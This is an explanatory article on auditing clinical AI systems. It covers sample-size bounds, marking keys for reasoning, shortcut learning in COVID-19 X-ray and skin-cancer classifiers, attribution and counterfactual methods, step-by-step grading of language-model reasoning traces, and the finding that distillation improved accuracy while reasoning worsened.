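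Access to full reasoning was wider until recently. Anthropic's *extended thinking* page from 2025 says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning and that customers could, in rare cases, arrange the same for Claude 4 models through the sales team. To repeat an older study of full traces on a current hosted model, an auditor would have to negotiate for access, and the provider's terms may depend on who the auditor is.

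A hospital can instead audit an open-weight model, which it can download and run itself. OpenAI's open-weight models provide their full reasoning, unlike its hosted ones, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to handle it. However, an audit of gpt-oss is not evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

Patient privacy can also limit access to a model. Claude Fable 5.2 requires 30-day data retention, and customers whose contracts forbid any retention can't normally use it. A hospital with such a contract would have to change it before an auditor could run real patient records through the model.

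### Reasoning that never becomes text

Even if a provider disclosed everything a model wrote, some of the reasoning would be missing. Claude models can skip written reasoning on simple requests, and Google notes that some reasoning steps consist of images and may have no text summary.

A language model does a lot of calculation inside its network for every word it writes, and it may settle on a diagnosis before writing any reasons. Some research models are designed to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Coconut, which researchers at Meta described in 2024, feeds its internal numerical state back in as the next input instead of turning it into words. This reasoning leaves no sentences for a clinician to grade, so the auditor has to test such a model like an image classifier, by altering the inputs and watching how the output changes.

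An auditor should record a missing reasoning trace as missing. Counting it as a trace with no errors would favor systems that write out less of their reasoning.

### Choosing the cases

The audit needs three sets of cases, each with its own results.

Routine cases are consecutive real patients from the setting the claim covers. They show how often problems arise in ordinary use, which cases chosen because they are interesting can't show.

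Rare but dangerous cases need a separate set because a routine sample contains too few of them. Liu and colleagues choose which dangers to prioritise by scoring each possible failure. In the hip fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury and no treatment needed) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The combined score only ranks the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against using it to measure safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk.

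Altered cases come in pairs that differ in one respect. One record might describe a headache that reached full strength within a minute, which suggests a bleed, and the other a headache that built up over two days. The auditor decides beforehand whether the advice should change. These cases can reveal what the system relies on, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails, because the auditor chose the alterations.

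If the auditor finds a new pattern of errors during the audit, as with the abnormal hips, they need to confirm it in a fresh sample, because anyone who compares enough small groups will find one that looks bad by chance.

### How many cases

Suppose the assistant handles 300 confirmed bleeds without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so the auditor can put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

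The **rule of three** gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 ÷ *n* on the failure rate after *n* cases with no failures. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, which gives approximately 2.996 ÷ *n* when *p* is small.

| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The first row shows why the dangerous cases need their own set. If 1 in 100 headache patients has a bleed, 3,000 routine cases will include only about 30 bleeds. Even if the AI caught all 30, its true miss rate could still be nearly one bleed in ten.

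A department that sees 2,000 such headaches a year would need 15 years to find 300 bleeds, so the auditor has to combine records from several hospitals or write some cases. Showing a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 bleeds, and grading alone would take 1,000 hours if two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every case.

Requiring zero failures also means that good systems will sometimes fail the audit. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the claim allows, would still have about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 cases. With one failure, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. The auditor could instead plan for about 475 cases and allow one failure, which also gives a bound of 1%. The same assistant would then pass about 92% of the time. The auditor has to choose that design at the start, because adding cases after a failure until the result looks acceptable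 invalidates the bound.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and represent the patients in the claim. Ten small variations on each of 30 records do not make 300 independent cases, and neither do ten runs of each record. Repeated runs are still useful, because a language model may give different advice on the same record. The rule also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean cases support a bound of 2%, not 1%.

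### Fixing the marking rules

Testing a system's reasoning requires a marking key that lists the conclusions the evidence supports at the point being assessed and the steps the case requires, whereas testing its final answers requires one reference answer per case.

Take a 54-year-old who arrives nine hours after a sudden, severe headache and whose CT scan is normal. CT is very good at detecting a bleed in the first six hours and less reliable after that, so this patient needs another test. Some doctors would choose a lumbar puncture, which looks for blood in the fluid around the spine. Others would choose CT angiography, which looks for a burst or bulging artery. The key might read:

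- **Required:** recognise that this scan does not rule out a bleed.
- **Required:** recommend a lumbar puncture or CT angiography.
- **Safety-critical error:** recommend discharge because the scan is normal.

If the answer key listed only the lumbar puncture, a sound response that recommended angiography would fail. Jiang and colleagues therefore want keys to specify the decisions a case requires and accept any clinically defensible route to them. Recommending discharge because the scan is normal would count as a safety-critical error even if the patient turned out to have only a migraine.

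Sometimes a response takes a reasonable route that nobody listed. A panel can then decide whether to accept it, preferably without knowing which system wrote it or what happened to the patient. If the key changes, Jiang and colleagues want graders to keep their original marks and regrade every response the change affects. The regraded cases have then helped to shape the rules, so the real test has to use a frozen key on cases nobody has scored. A pilot on 10 to 20 cases can catch many of these problems early. (Their own rubric is still a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether different graders would reach the same scores with it.)

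Grading errors by severity keeps a trivial one from counting as much as a dangerous one. Jiang and colleagues also report safety-critical errors separately, so that clear writing and good scores elsewhere can't offset them. Graders who can't tell whether a step is right should mark it "indeterminate" rather than pass or fail it, and the auditor should report how often this happens.

The pass marks come last. For the headache assistant they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

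| Set | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patients | 300 | At most 8 with a clinically important reasoning error, for an upper bound just under 5% |
| Patients with a confirmed bleed | 475 | At most 1 with an error that could lead a doctor to miss the bleed, for an upper bound of about 1% |
| Altered pairs | 100 | Advice changes, or stays the same, as the key requires in at least 95 |

There is no formula for the right numbers. Ideally they would reflect how well doctors do the same task, but Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely measure this outside a few screening programmes. They also suggest agreeing "hard stop" thresholds, minimum levels of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the system.

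Once the hospital and the auditor agree on the claim, cases, key and pass marks, they should record them in a document, then date and lock it. Someone with no stake in the result should hold the locked copy.

### Keeping records

Another team should be able to work out what the auditor tested and where the data came from. Liu and colleagues ask developers for a datasheet describing how they collected and labelled the data, and a diagram of how the data is processed before it reaches the model. They consider the full training data a low priority, since the model's errors on that data often have little to do with its errors in use. A description of the training data is more practical and can show which patients are under-represented.

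For systems that look up medical evidence, Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose logging the question, the patient data, the passages retrieved and each processing step. The log would also record the exact version of every guideline and every update to the collection. If an assistant gave outdated advice in March, an auditor could check whether the newer guideline was available to it at the time. The log would be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change would show. Nobody has built this design, so the paper offers no evidence on its cost or on whether clinicians would use it.

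With hosted language models, the record also needs the exact model name, the date, the full instructions and the settings. If a request doesn't specify an effort level, Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, so the same code can test the two models under different conditions. Reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 can be reused only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If an outside auditor replays a hospital's stored conversation from an unlinked account, the model continues without its earlier reasoning and may give different advice.

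The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that high-risk systems log events automatically and that their providers keep the logs for at least six months. Alu and Oluwadare expect most clinical AI to be classed as high-risk. Six months is too short for many audits, because a cancer that a system misses on a scan may not be discovered for a year or more. The hospital should therefore agree on a longer period before the system receives any patient data.

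## Auditing models that write no reasoning

Image classifiers and risk models produce no written reasoning, so an auditor has to infer what they rely on, mostly by changing the input and checking how the output changes. One of the best-documented audits of this kind comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### COVID-19 detectors that learned where an X-ray came from

In 2020 many research groups published models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high scores. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out that several of these groups had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. A model could therefore tell infected from uninfected patients by any consistent difference between the sources, even one that had nothing to do with their lungs.

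According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the original groups tended to publish instructions rather than finished models, so the auditors had to rebuild the models. They built one dataset in the usual way, combining 408 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, many of them cropped from journal articles, with 112,120 from a single US hospital. They built a second dataset from one region of Spain, then tested each model on new X-rays from its own sources and from elsewhere.

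*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports the results as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The thesis also adds a third dataset, in which the infected and uninfected patients came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period.

| Training data | AUC, same sources | AUC, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Usual mix of public sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| One Spanish region, different hospitals and years | 0.995 | 0.70 |
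| Same Spanish hospitals, same period | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The first model lost 47% of its advantage over guessing when it met X-rays from elsewhere, and the second lost 60%. (A university news article, Allen School (2021), describes accuracy as falling by half, which is roughly true of this advantage but not of accuracy itself.)

A fall like this doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because X-rays in journal articles might show more obvious disease than ordinary ones. The auditors tested this explanation by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the fall remained. It also remained with simpler models and with designs that other groups had made specifically for COVID-19.

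To find out what the models were using, the auditors made saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the markers that radiographers add to show left and right.

The auditors then edited the X-rays. In one example, they swapped the markers between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The model's estimated probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. They also tried swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the reported p-value implies that only four of those raised the estimate more. Across 20 randomly chosen X-rays, the markers also had a much larger effect than random patches.

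The auditors cropped the edges of the X-rays to remove the markers and retrained the models, but performance on X-rays from other sources did not improve, probably because the models could still use other shortcuts. Better data helped more. The third dataset had about a twentieth as many images as the second, and the model trained on it scored much lower on X-rays from its own sources but higher on those from other sources.

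Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. Infected patients were more often male in each of the first two datasets, and the auditors showed that the same type of network could learn to identify a patient's sex from an X-ray. A model that relied on sex would keep part of its score at the second hospital without detecting any disease. The auditors thought their models probably did this but did not isolate the effect.

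DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

### How saliency maps can mislead

Some of the original developers had also made saliency maps and reported no shortcuts, but they each published between one and three maps. DeGrave recommends examining a large random sample instead, and sorted 100 X-rays from each of two datasets by whether its saliency map highlighted a marker.

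There are many ways to calculate a saliency map. The COVID-19 audit used one called Expected Gradients, which gives pixel *i* the score

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here *x* is the patient's image, *x′* is a comparison image and *f* is the model's output. The method gradually changes the comparison image into the patient's image and measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. It multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the two images at that pixel, then averages over many comparison images.

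The scores therefore depend on the comparison images. If these all have the same marker in the same place as the patient's X-ray, the difference is zero, so the marker scores zero however much the model relies on it. An auditor can check for this by repeating the calculation with a different comparison set. The COVID-19 auditors did so for a few X-rays and got similar maps.

A saliency map also shows which part of an image influences the model's output, but not which feature of that part matters. In a photograph of a mole, the pigment, the texture and any reflection from the camera flash may occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the mole doesn't distinguish between them. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, Su-In Lee, who led the laboratory behind the COVID-19 audit, gives this as a reason for using a different method in dermatology.

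### Altering an image until the answer changes

The alternative is a counterfactual image, a realistic version of an image that gets a different answer from the classifier. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes:

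1. **Obtain the classifier.** The researchers needed the model weights. They extracted two sets from the installation files of Android apps, but the developers of some other systems refused to share theirs.
2. **Train an image generator.** The generator learns to alter a photograph so that it still looks real and resembles the original, but gets a chosen score from the classifier. The researchers modified an earlier technique to discourage changes that don't affect the score.
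3. **Make pairs.** For each photograph, the generator makes one version that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant. In one example, the app Scanoma scored the original at 0.82 and the two versions at 0.08 and 0.94.
4. **Remove bad pairs.** The researchers dropped pairs that failed to change the classifier's answer, and dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws.
5. **Name the differences.** Two dermatologists independently described what differed within each pair, without knowing which classifier it came from or which version was "malignant". They began in their own words, and the researchers later turned common descriptions into a list.
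6. **Count the differences and their direction.** If the malignant versions had darker moles at least twice as often as the benign versions, the researchers recorded dark pigment as pushing the classifier towards melanoma.
7. **Sort the features.** The researchers compared each feature with the dermatology literature and with the opinions of two board-certified dermatologists.

This kind of audit takes a lot of work. The final set had 192 photographs, or 960 pairs across five classifiers. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, each dermatologist would need about 24 hours to review them all. The researchers also trained ten generators, each of which took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

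### What the five skin classifiers relied on

Some of the photographs were ordinary and others were dermoscopic, taken through a magnifying device that shows deeper layers of the skin. The table gives some of the main findings.

| Classifier | Features dermatologists also use | Doubtful or misused features |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepDerm**, a reproduction of a well-known academic model | Dark pigment, irregular pigment networks | A pinker image lowers the melanoma score |
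| **ModelDerm 2018**, an academic model with a later version approved in Europe | Number of colours, uneven borders | Dark pigment lowers the score in dermoscopic images, the reverse of what dermatologists expect |
| **Scanoma**, a phone app | Dark pigment, irregular pigment networks | A pinker image raises the score, and a net-like texture in the surrounding skin lowers it |
| **Smart Skin Cancer Detection**, a phone app | Dark pigment, irregular pigment networks | Darker surrounding skin raises the score |
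| **SIIM-ISIC**, a smaller version of a competition winner | Dark pigment, a blue-white veil over the lesion | Darker surrounding skin raises the score, and the overall brightness of the image affects it |

ModelDerm was trained without dermoscopic images, which partly explains its result. Darker surrounding skin affected all five classifiers in ordinary photographs, and it affected SIIM-ISIC most often.

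The researchers checked the findings about pinkness by changing the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs without a generator. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's average score and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. A change of lighting could therefore make one classifier's result more reassuring and the other's more alarming for the same mole.

Finding the features was easier than sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Lighting has no plausible link to cancer. Brown spots on the surrounding skin are harder to classify, because they can be a sign of sun damage, a risk factor for melanoma. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma uses them, but DeGrave cites a later study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles, so an unfamiliar feature may be one that doctors have overlooked.

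The method can also explain individual errors. Scanoma wrongly called one benign mole malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy too. It misclassified another benign mole partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture. Both errors lower the app's accuracy score equally, but only the second suggests a fault in what the app has learned.

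The findings on skin tone are less certain. The 2023 preprint presents the darker surrounding skin in "malignant" images as evidence of how classifiers could become biased against patients with dark skin. DeGrave's thesis is more cautious, because dim lighting and dark skin can look alike in these images, and the results of further experiments with brightness depended on the method.

### Google's one-change-at-a-time method

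Google's StylEx also generates counterfactual images. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a version for medicine that changes one visual attribute at a time and automatically ranks the attributes by their effect on the classifier. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and other experts then interprets the highest-ranked attributes. The panel doesn't have to separate several simultaneous changes, which the dermatologists had to do.

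The Google team tried the method on eight tasks, some of which had known answers. For example, it correctly picked out the spoke-like opacities of a cataract. It also showed that thicker eyeliner made a classifier predict lower haemoglobin, a blood measurement, probably because women wear more makeup than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin.

Another classifier predicted patients' race from chest X-rays partly by using the position of the collarbones. Collarbones look different when a patient is X-rayed in bed rather than standing, and the proportion of bed X-rays in the dataset differed by race.

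Lang and Cole-Lewis warn that StylEx doesn't establish causality. It can show that adding eyeliner to a photograph changes the prediction, but someone who knows about makeup and anaemia has to work out why. Their panel sorted associations into four groups: known, reported in the literature but needing more study, new, and probably due to confounding or bias. This is more useful than sorting them only as valid or invalid, because features like the brown spots don't fit neatly into either category.

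### Attribution scores for risk models

Auditors of risk models usually start with SHAP or LIME, which give each input a score for its share of the prediction.

SHAP starts from a comparison patient and swaps in the real patient's values one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction. These changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula that roughly matches the model's predictions for records similar to the patient's.

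Suppose a sepsis model gives a risk of 70% to patients who have both a fever and high lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply), and 10% to everyone else. A patient with both gets 70%. Starting from a comparison patient with neither, SHAP calculates:

- **Fever first:** fever adds 0 points, then lactate adds 60.
- **Lactate first:** lactate adds 0 points, then fever adds 60.
- **Average:** 30 points each.

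Without the fever, the model would give a risk of 10%, but a doctor might conclude from the scores that it would give 40%. The scores don't show that the model raises the risk only when both findings are present. They would also change if the comparison patient already had a fever. The fever would then get 0 points and the lactate 60, even though the model and the real patient were the same.

LIME has a similar problem with combinations, because a formula that adds up separate effects can't represent a rule that depends on two features together. LIME also samples randomly, so two runs on the same patient may give different scores. Sonna and Grastien (2026) object to both methods in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* because they are approximations, can miss interactions and offer no formal guarantees.

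Attribution scores are still a quick way to find suspicious inputs, such as a billing code that ranks above every vital sign. The auditor can then change that input in a set of records and run the model again. This is easier than with images because it doesn't require an image generator, but the altered records should describe patients who could exist.

### The smallest set of findings that settles the answer

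Sonna and Grastien propose abductive explanations instead. An abductive explanation is a set of a patient's findings that guarantees the model's answer, whatever the other findings are. Removing any one finding from the set would break the guarantee. A patient can have several such sets.

These sets test how a model handles critical symptoms, which are findings a clinician can act on without further information. For example, a child with a fever and a rash that doesn't fade under pressure may have meningococcal disease, a dangerous bacterial infection, and needs urgent treatment.

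Suppose such a child arrives by ambulance without a stiff neck, and an invented model, A, correctly flags the case as urgent. The auditor starts with all four findings and tries dropping each in turn:

1. **No stiff neck:** the model flags the child with or without a stiff neck, so the auditor drops this finding.
2. **Rash:** the model still flags the child without the rash, so the auditor drops this too.
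3. **Fever:** without a fever, the model might not flag the child, so this stays.
4. **Ambulance:** a child who came by car might not be flagged, so this stays.

The explanation is {fever, ambulance}. Model A gives the right answer but ignores the rash, and it would miss a child with the same symptoms whose parents drove to the hospital.

A second model, B, flags any child who has a fever together with either the rash or an ambulance arrival. It has two explanations for the same patient:

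| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Smallest sufficient sets** | {fever, ambulance} | {fever, rash} and {fever, ambulance} |
| **Every set includes the critical symptoms** | No | No |
| **At least one set includes them** | No | Yes |
| **Same child arrives by car** | Missed | Flagged |

Sonna and Grastien first require every explanation to include the critical symptoms, then suggest a looser test that requires only one explanation to include them. Model B fails the strict test but passes the looser one. The looser test suits this danger better, since model B never misses a child with both critical symptoms. But it would also pass a model that sent many children for urgent treatment just because they had a fever and came by ambulance.

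The paper's experiments are weak evidence for the method. They use small public datasets and simple models, and the 357 cases described as positive in the breast-cancer dataset appear to be the benign ones. The "critical" rule for that dataset, which the researchers derived from the data, describes tumours with few indentations, and these are usually benign. A clinician reviewing the rule would probably have noticed the problem.

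The guarantee is also harder to use outside small models with yes-or-no inputs. Checking every possible combination quickly becomes impractical for a large network. With an image, the answer would be a set of pixels, which might mean nothing to a doctor.

### What these methods cannot establish

None of these methods can show that a model is free of shortcuts. Dermatologists can only name differences they notice and have words for. Classifiers can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina and race from an X-ray, and researchers still can't fully explain how. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) warns that models may be able to use such hidden cues as shortcuts in many kinds of medical image.

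The image generator also limits what the audit can find. DeGrave suspects that it rarely changes the size of a mole, so the audit could miss a classifier that depends on size. The audit reveals little about things that appear in few of the photographs, such as stitches, or about how two features work together.

The counts also don't measure how much each feature affects the score. The dermatologists may have mentioned dark pigment often because it is easy to see, while a subtler change had a larger effect. To find out how many patients a shortcut harms, the auditor has to compare error rates in patients with and without the feature.

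### Audits of models in clinical use

Few published audits appear to cover image models that hospitals now use. Recent work has focused on research models and new techniques. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines a research model, and *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a tool that edits chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts.

Auditors can also test the data before anyone trains a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses small networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If the sharpness detector can tell infected from uninfected patients, a diagnostic model could learn to rely on sharpness too. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

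Skin apps are a particular concern because people use them without a doctor. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) reported that the FDA had approved no image-based AI for dermatology, although many such apps were available in app stores and Europe had approved some models.

One of the few examples involving an approved product is a skin-cancer detector approved in Europe. DeGrave's thesis reports that investigators compared its output before and after the patient's skin was marked with surgical ink, and found that the ink affected the result. The test requires no access to the model's weights, so a hospital could repeat it on any skin classifier it is considering buying.

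## Grading written reasoning step by step

When a language model writes out its reasoning, an auditor can read it directly instead of inferring it from altered images. Giving the whole trace a single mark, however, can hide serious errors. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, planted errors in traces, had a small language model score the traces on several qualities, and combined the scores into one number. Adding steps from an unrelated case, or replacing existing steps with them, lowered that number by 27% to 51%. Multiplying figures in the trace by 2 to 10, or deleting key steps, lowered it by only 4% to 7%.

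The researchers conclude that reorganising the reasoning harms it more than individual factual errors do. Another possible explanation is that the score barely changes when a number is wrong, which would be worrying in medicine, where a tenfold dosing error can kill. Grading each step separately makes such errors harder to miss.

### The procedure

1. **Split the trace into steps.** Numbered points or paragraphs will usually do. The auditor should use the same rule for every system, because a longer step contains more claims and one false claim is enough to fail it.
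2. **Check the facts in each step.** The grader sees the case and a single step, and marks the step correct, wrong or uncertain. Hiding the other steps stops a persuasive story from carrying a false claim. The grader also ignores tone, so a false statement fails whether the model wrote it boldly or cautiously.
3. **Check the inferences.** This requires the whole trace. Jiang and colleagues ask whether each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence so far, which is a looser standard than logical proof, because diagnosis deals in probabilities.
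4. **Look for missing steps.** The grader compares the trace with the required steps in the marking key.
5. **Calculate the step-error rate.** This is the number of wrong steps divided by the number of wrong and correct steps together. Uncertain steps stay out of the calculation.

The step-error rate covers only the factual check. Unsound inferences and missing steps need their own counts.

### A short trace graded by hand

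The patient from the earlier marking key is a 54-year-old who arrives nine hours after a sudden, severe headache and has a normal CT scan. In this example, the assistant writes six steps and recommends CT angiography, an acceptable answer under the key.

| Step | Facts | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A headache this severe from the start could be a bleed. | Correct | Sound |
| 2. CT becomes less reliable after six hours. | Correct | None |
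| 3. Every patient with a bleed has a stiff neck, and this patient does not. | Wrong | None |
| 4. The pain eased after paracetamol, so a bleed is unlikely. | Correct | Unsound |
| 5. Headaches like this are more often migraines in people who work nights. | Uncertain | None |
| 6. The patient should have CT angiography today. | Correct | Missing a link |

One step is wrong and four are correct, so the step-error rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%.

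The rate doesn't reflect two further problems with the trace. Painkillers can also ease the pain of a bleed, so the conclusion in step 4 doesn't follow. And the trace never applies step 2 to this patient, whose scan came too late to rule out a bleed. The key requires that point, and without it step 6 is unsupported.

Step 4 is also a borderline case for the factual check. The pain did ease, but a strict grader might fail the step because it wrongly calls a bleed unlikely, and the rate would then be 40%. Graders need a written rule for such steps before they start.

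### A model whose answers improved while its reasoning got worse

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, used step-by-step grading to audit distillation, a common way of building small models. A strong "teacher" model writes out solutions, and a smaller "student" model trains on them. (The lead author, at the University of Glasgow, is not the Jiang behind the proposed rubric.)

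The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2 and the student was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The student trained on 20,356 worked solutions to MedQA questions, all ending in the right answer. The Glasgow team then tested it on 1,273 new questions. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, graded the steps. It received the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, with instructions to ignore tone.

| | Before training | After training |
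|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Step-error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Step-error rate where both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |

The student's stated confidence also matched its accuracy better after training, so it had improved on every standard measure. But half of its gradable steps now contained an error, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. On one kidney question, both versions chose the right option, but the trained one confused a failure to dilute urine with a failure to concentrate it.

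The share of steps that were wrong rose partly because the trained student wrote fewer steps, 7.0 per trace instead of 8.8. But the number of wrong steps also rose, from about 2.4 per trace before training to 3.2 after, calculated from the published counts.

The last row of the table covers 784 questions. When collecting training data for the next model, developers often keep only the traces that reach the right answer. This result suggests that this filter would still let through many false statements.

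The answers could improve at the same time because the student was mostly choosing better among options it had already considered. Training turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones and 40 right ones into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had been the runner-up before training. A small shift in votes can change a multiple-choice answer without correcting the medical claims in the reasoning. The researchers think the student learned to write like its teacher without acquiring the knowledge to support each sentence, though they haven't established the cause.

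The wording of the traces would have given readers little warning that the reasoning had become less reliable overall. Cautious wording was about as common after training as before, and in both versions a cautiously worded step was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than a confident one.

### The clinicians' check and the controls

Two clinical experts independently graded 450 of the steps, 150 each from the untrained student, the trained student and the teacher. They didn't know which model had written a step or how Kimi had graded it. When the results were weighted to match the full set of traces, the student's error rate rose from 22.8% before training to 35.8% after by the first expert's grades, and from 23.7% to 36.6% by the second's. Both experts found the teacher's steps the most accurate.

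The clinicians also found an increase, but a smaller one of about 13 percentage points, and they found lower error rates throughout. Most of the errors they found were substantive. In the trained student's steps, the first clinician classed 48 of 53 errors as medically false or clinically critical, and the second classed 54 of 56 as such.

The team also varied the method to see whether the increase would disappear. The figures below are the change averaged across questions, which is 16.1 points for the main audit rather than the 19.7 implied by the pooled rates.

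| Version of the audit | Increase in step-error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Main audit | 16.1 |
| Judge doesn't see the correct answer | 14.2 |
| Each version's steps rewritten in the other's style | 18.6 |
| Traces split into chunks of sentences | 13.4 |
| Traces split into fixed numbers of words | 15.2 |
| Student trained without solutions where the teacher saw the answer | 11.8 |

These checks make it unlikely that writing style or the splitting rule explains the increase. They also show that a step-error rate means little unless the reader knows how the text was split. On the first 500 questions, the untrained student's rate was 31.0% when its text was split into its own steps and 60.1% when the same text was split into sentence chunks.

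The other model judges provide weaker evidence. Two smaller ones also found more errors after training, but they skipped between 52% and 76% of steps. If every skipped step was correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for the other. The estimated size of the increase depends mainly on Kimi and the two clinicians.

### Where the effect shrank or vanished

The same problem appeared in other models and on a second medical exam. Errors rose from 31.2% to 45.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. They rose by less in larger versions of Qwen3, from 31.5% to 37.9% with 14 billion parameters and from 22.8% to 30.6% with 32 billion. On the second exam, MedMCQA, the original student's errors rose from 32.2% to 49.5% with no gain in accuracy.

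The effect disappeared in two settings. On school science questions, where the student was already 92.6% accurate before training and wrote short explanations, its step-error rate went from 9.2% to 8.6%. When Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, trained on the medical solutions, its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6% and its step-error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%.

On school mathematics problems, errors rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, but the teacher's steps were less reliable than the untrained student's, so the student may just have learned to imitate worse reasoning.

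The danger therefore seems greatest when a fairly capable student learns to write long explanations for short answers. The team trained each student only once and tested no leading commercial model, so the 50.3% figure can't be used to estimate the error rate of a product like Claude Fable 5.2. Given this result, though, a developer can't assume the reasoning is still as good after an update raises accuracy.

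### Comparing a trace with an expert's reasoning

A model could get a step-error rate of zero by writing a single correct sentence. MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions, measures missing steps. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, had ten medical experts write the reasoning steps for the questions. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and a third settled disagreements. A model's score is the share of the experts' steps that appear in its explanation.

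One question concerns a 62-year-old who develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on the chest X-ray a week after entering hospital with a stroke. It asks which bacterium is the likely cause. The expert steps are:

1. The fever and blood results suggest a bacterial infection.
2. The timing suggests pneumonia caught in hospital.
3. *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in patients like this one.

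Llama 3.3 70B made the first two points but then chose the wrong bacterium. Zhou and colleagues still gave its reasoning two out of three.

Experts' average reasoning scores for the twelve models ranged from 0.453 to 0.759. MedGemma-27B, a small medical model, scored highest, although it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the best accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score. This may partly reflect how much each model writes down, since o3's raw reasoning was hidden and graders could credit only the steps in its visible explanation. Some models may also have seen the questions and answers in training, since all 500 came from public datasets.

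The score has the opposite weakness to the step-error rate, because it does not penalize false statements. An explanation with all three expert steps and a dangerous drug dose would get full marks, so an auditor needs both measures.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, could replace the expert graders. When the judge had the expert steps, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model under test. Without them, it had to determine which steps a question required, and the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. It also gave every model a high score, between 0.82 and 0.91.

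The judge took 52 minutes to do what took the experts about 62 hours. This comparison leaves out the time the experts spent writing the reference steps, and the judge was nearly useless without those steps. The experts and the judge also checked for the same listed steps, so they were more likely to agree than if each had assessed the reasoning from scratch.

### The King's College London rubric

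Jiang and colleagues at King's College London proposed a rubric, first published in September 2026, that covers more than factual errors and missing steps. It has seven domains, most of them divided into several parts that a grader scores from 1 to 5.

| Domain | What the grader assesses |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether statements are true and the patient's record supports them |
| Reasoning process | Whether inferences hold, steps connect, and nothing important is missing or padded |
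| Diagnostic reasoning | The summary of the problem, the list of possible diagnoses and the choice of tests |
| Temporal reasoning | The order of events and the direction of trends |
| Uncertainty | Whether confidence fits the evidence and changes with new findings |
| Clinical safety | Recognition of emergencies, avoidance of harm and resistance to misleading suggestions |
| Communication | Clarity and suitability for the reader |

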